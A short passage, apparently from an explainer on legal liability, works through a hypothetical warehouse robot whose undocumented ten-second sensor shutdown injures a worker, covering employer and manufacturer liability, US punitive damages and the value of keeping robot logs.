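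Suppose pressing the button also switches off the robot's obstacle detection for ten seconds, and the manual doesn't mention it. The supervisor checks the camera, but the man is kneeling in a blind spot. She has taken reasonable care, and the manufacturer is strictly liable for the defect. The employer may have done nothing wrong either, but the Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 treats the employer as negligent if the defect was somebody else's fault. The injured man can therefore claim from his employer, which can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

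An American jury could add punitive damages if engineers had known about the ten seconds from accidents elsewhere and said nothing. The injured man would first have to prove what the engineers knew, and the manufacturer would hold most of the evidence. According to Marquette University Law School, there were suggestions in the *Benavides* trial that Tesla had deleted crash data its cars normally keep. A warehouse that keeps its own copy of the robots' logs could much more easily show that the machine was at fault, not the person who pressed the button.
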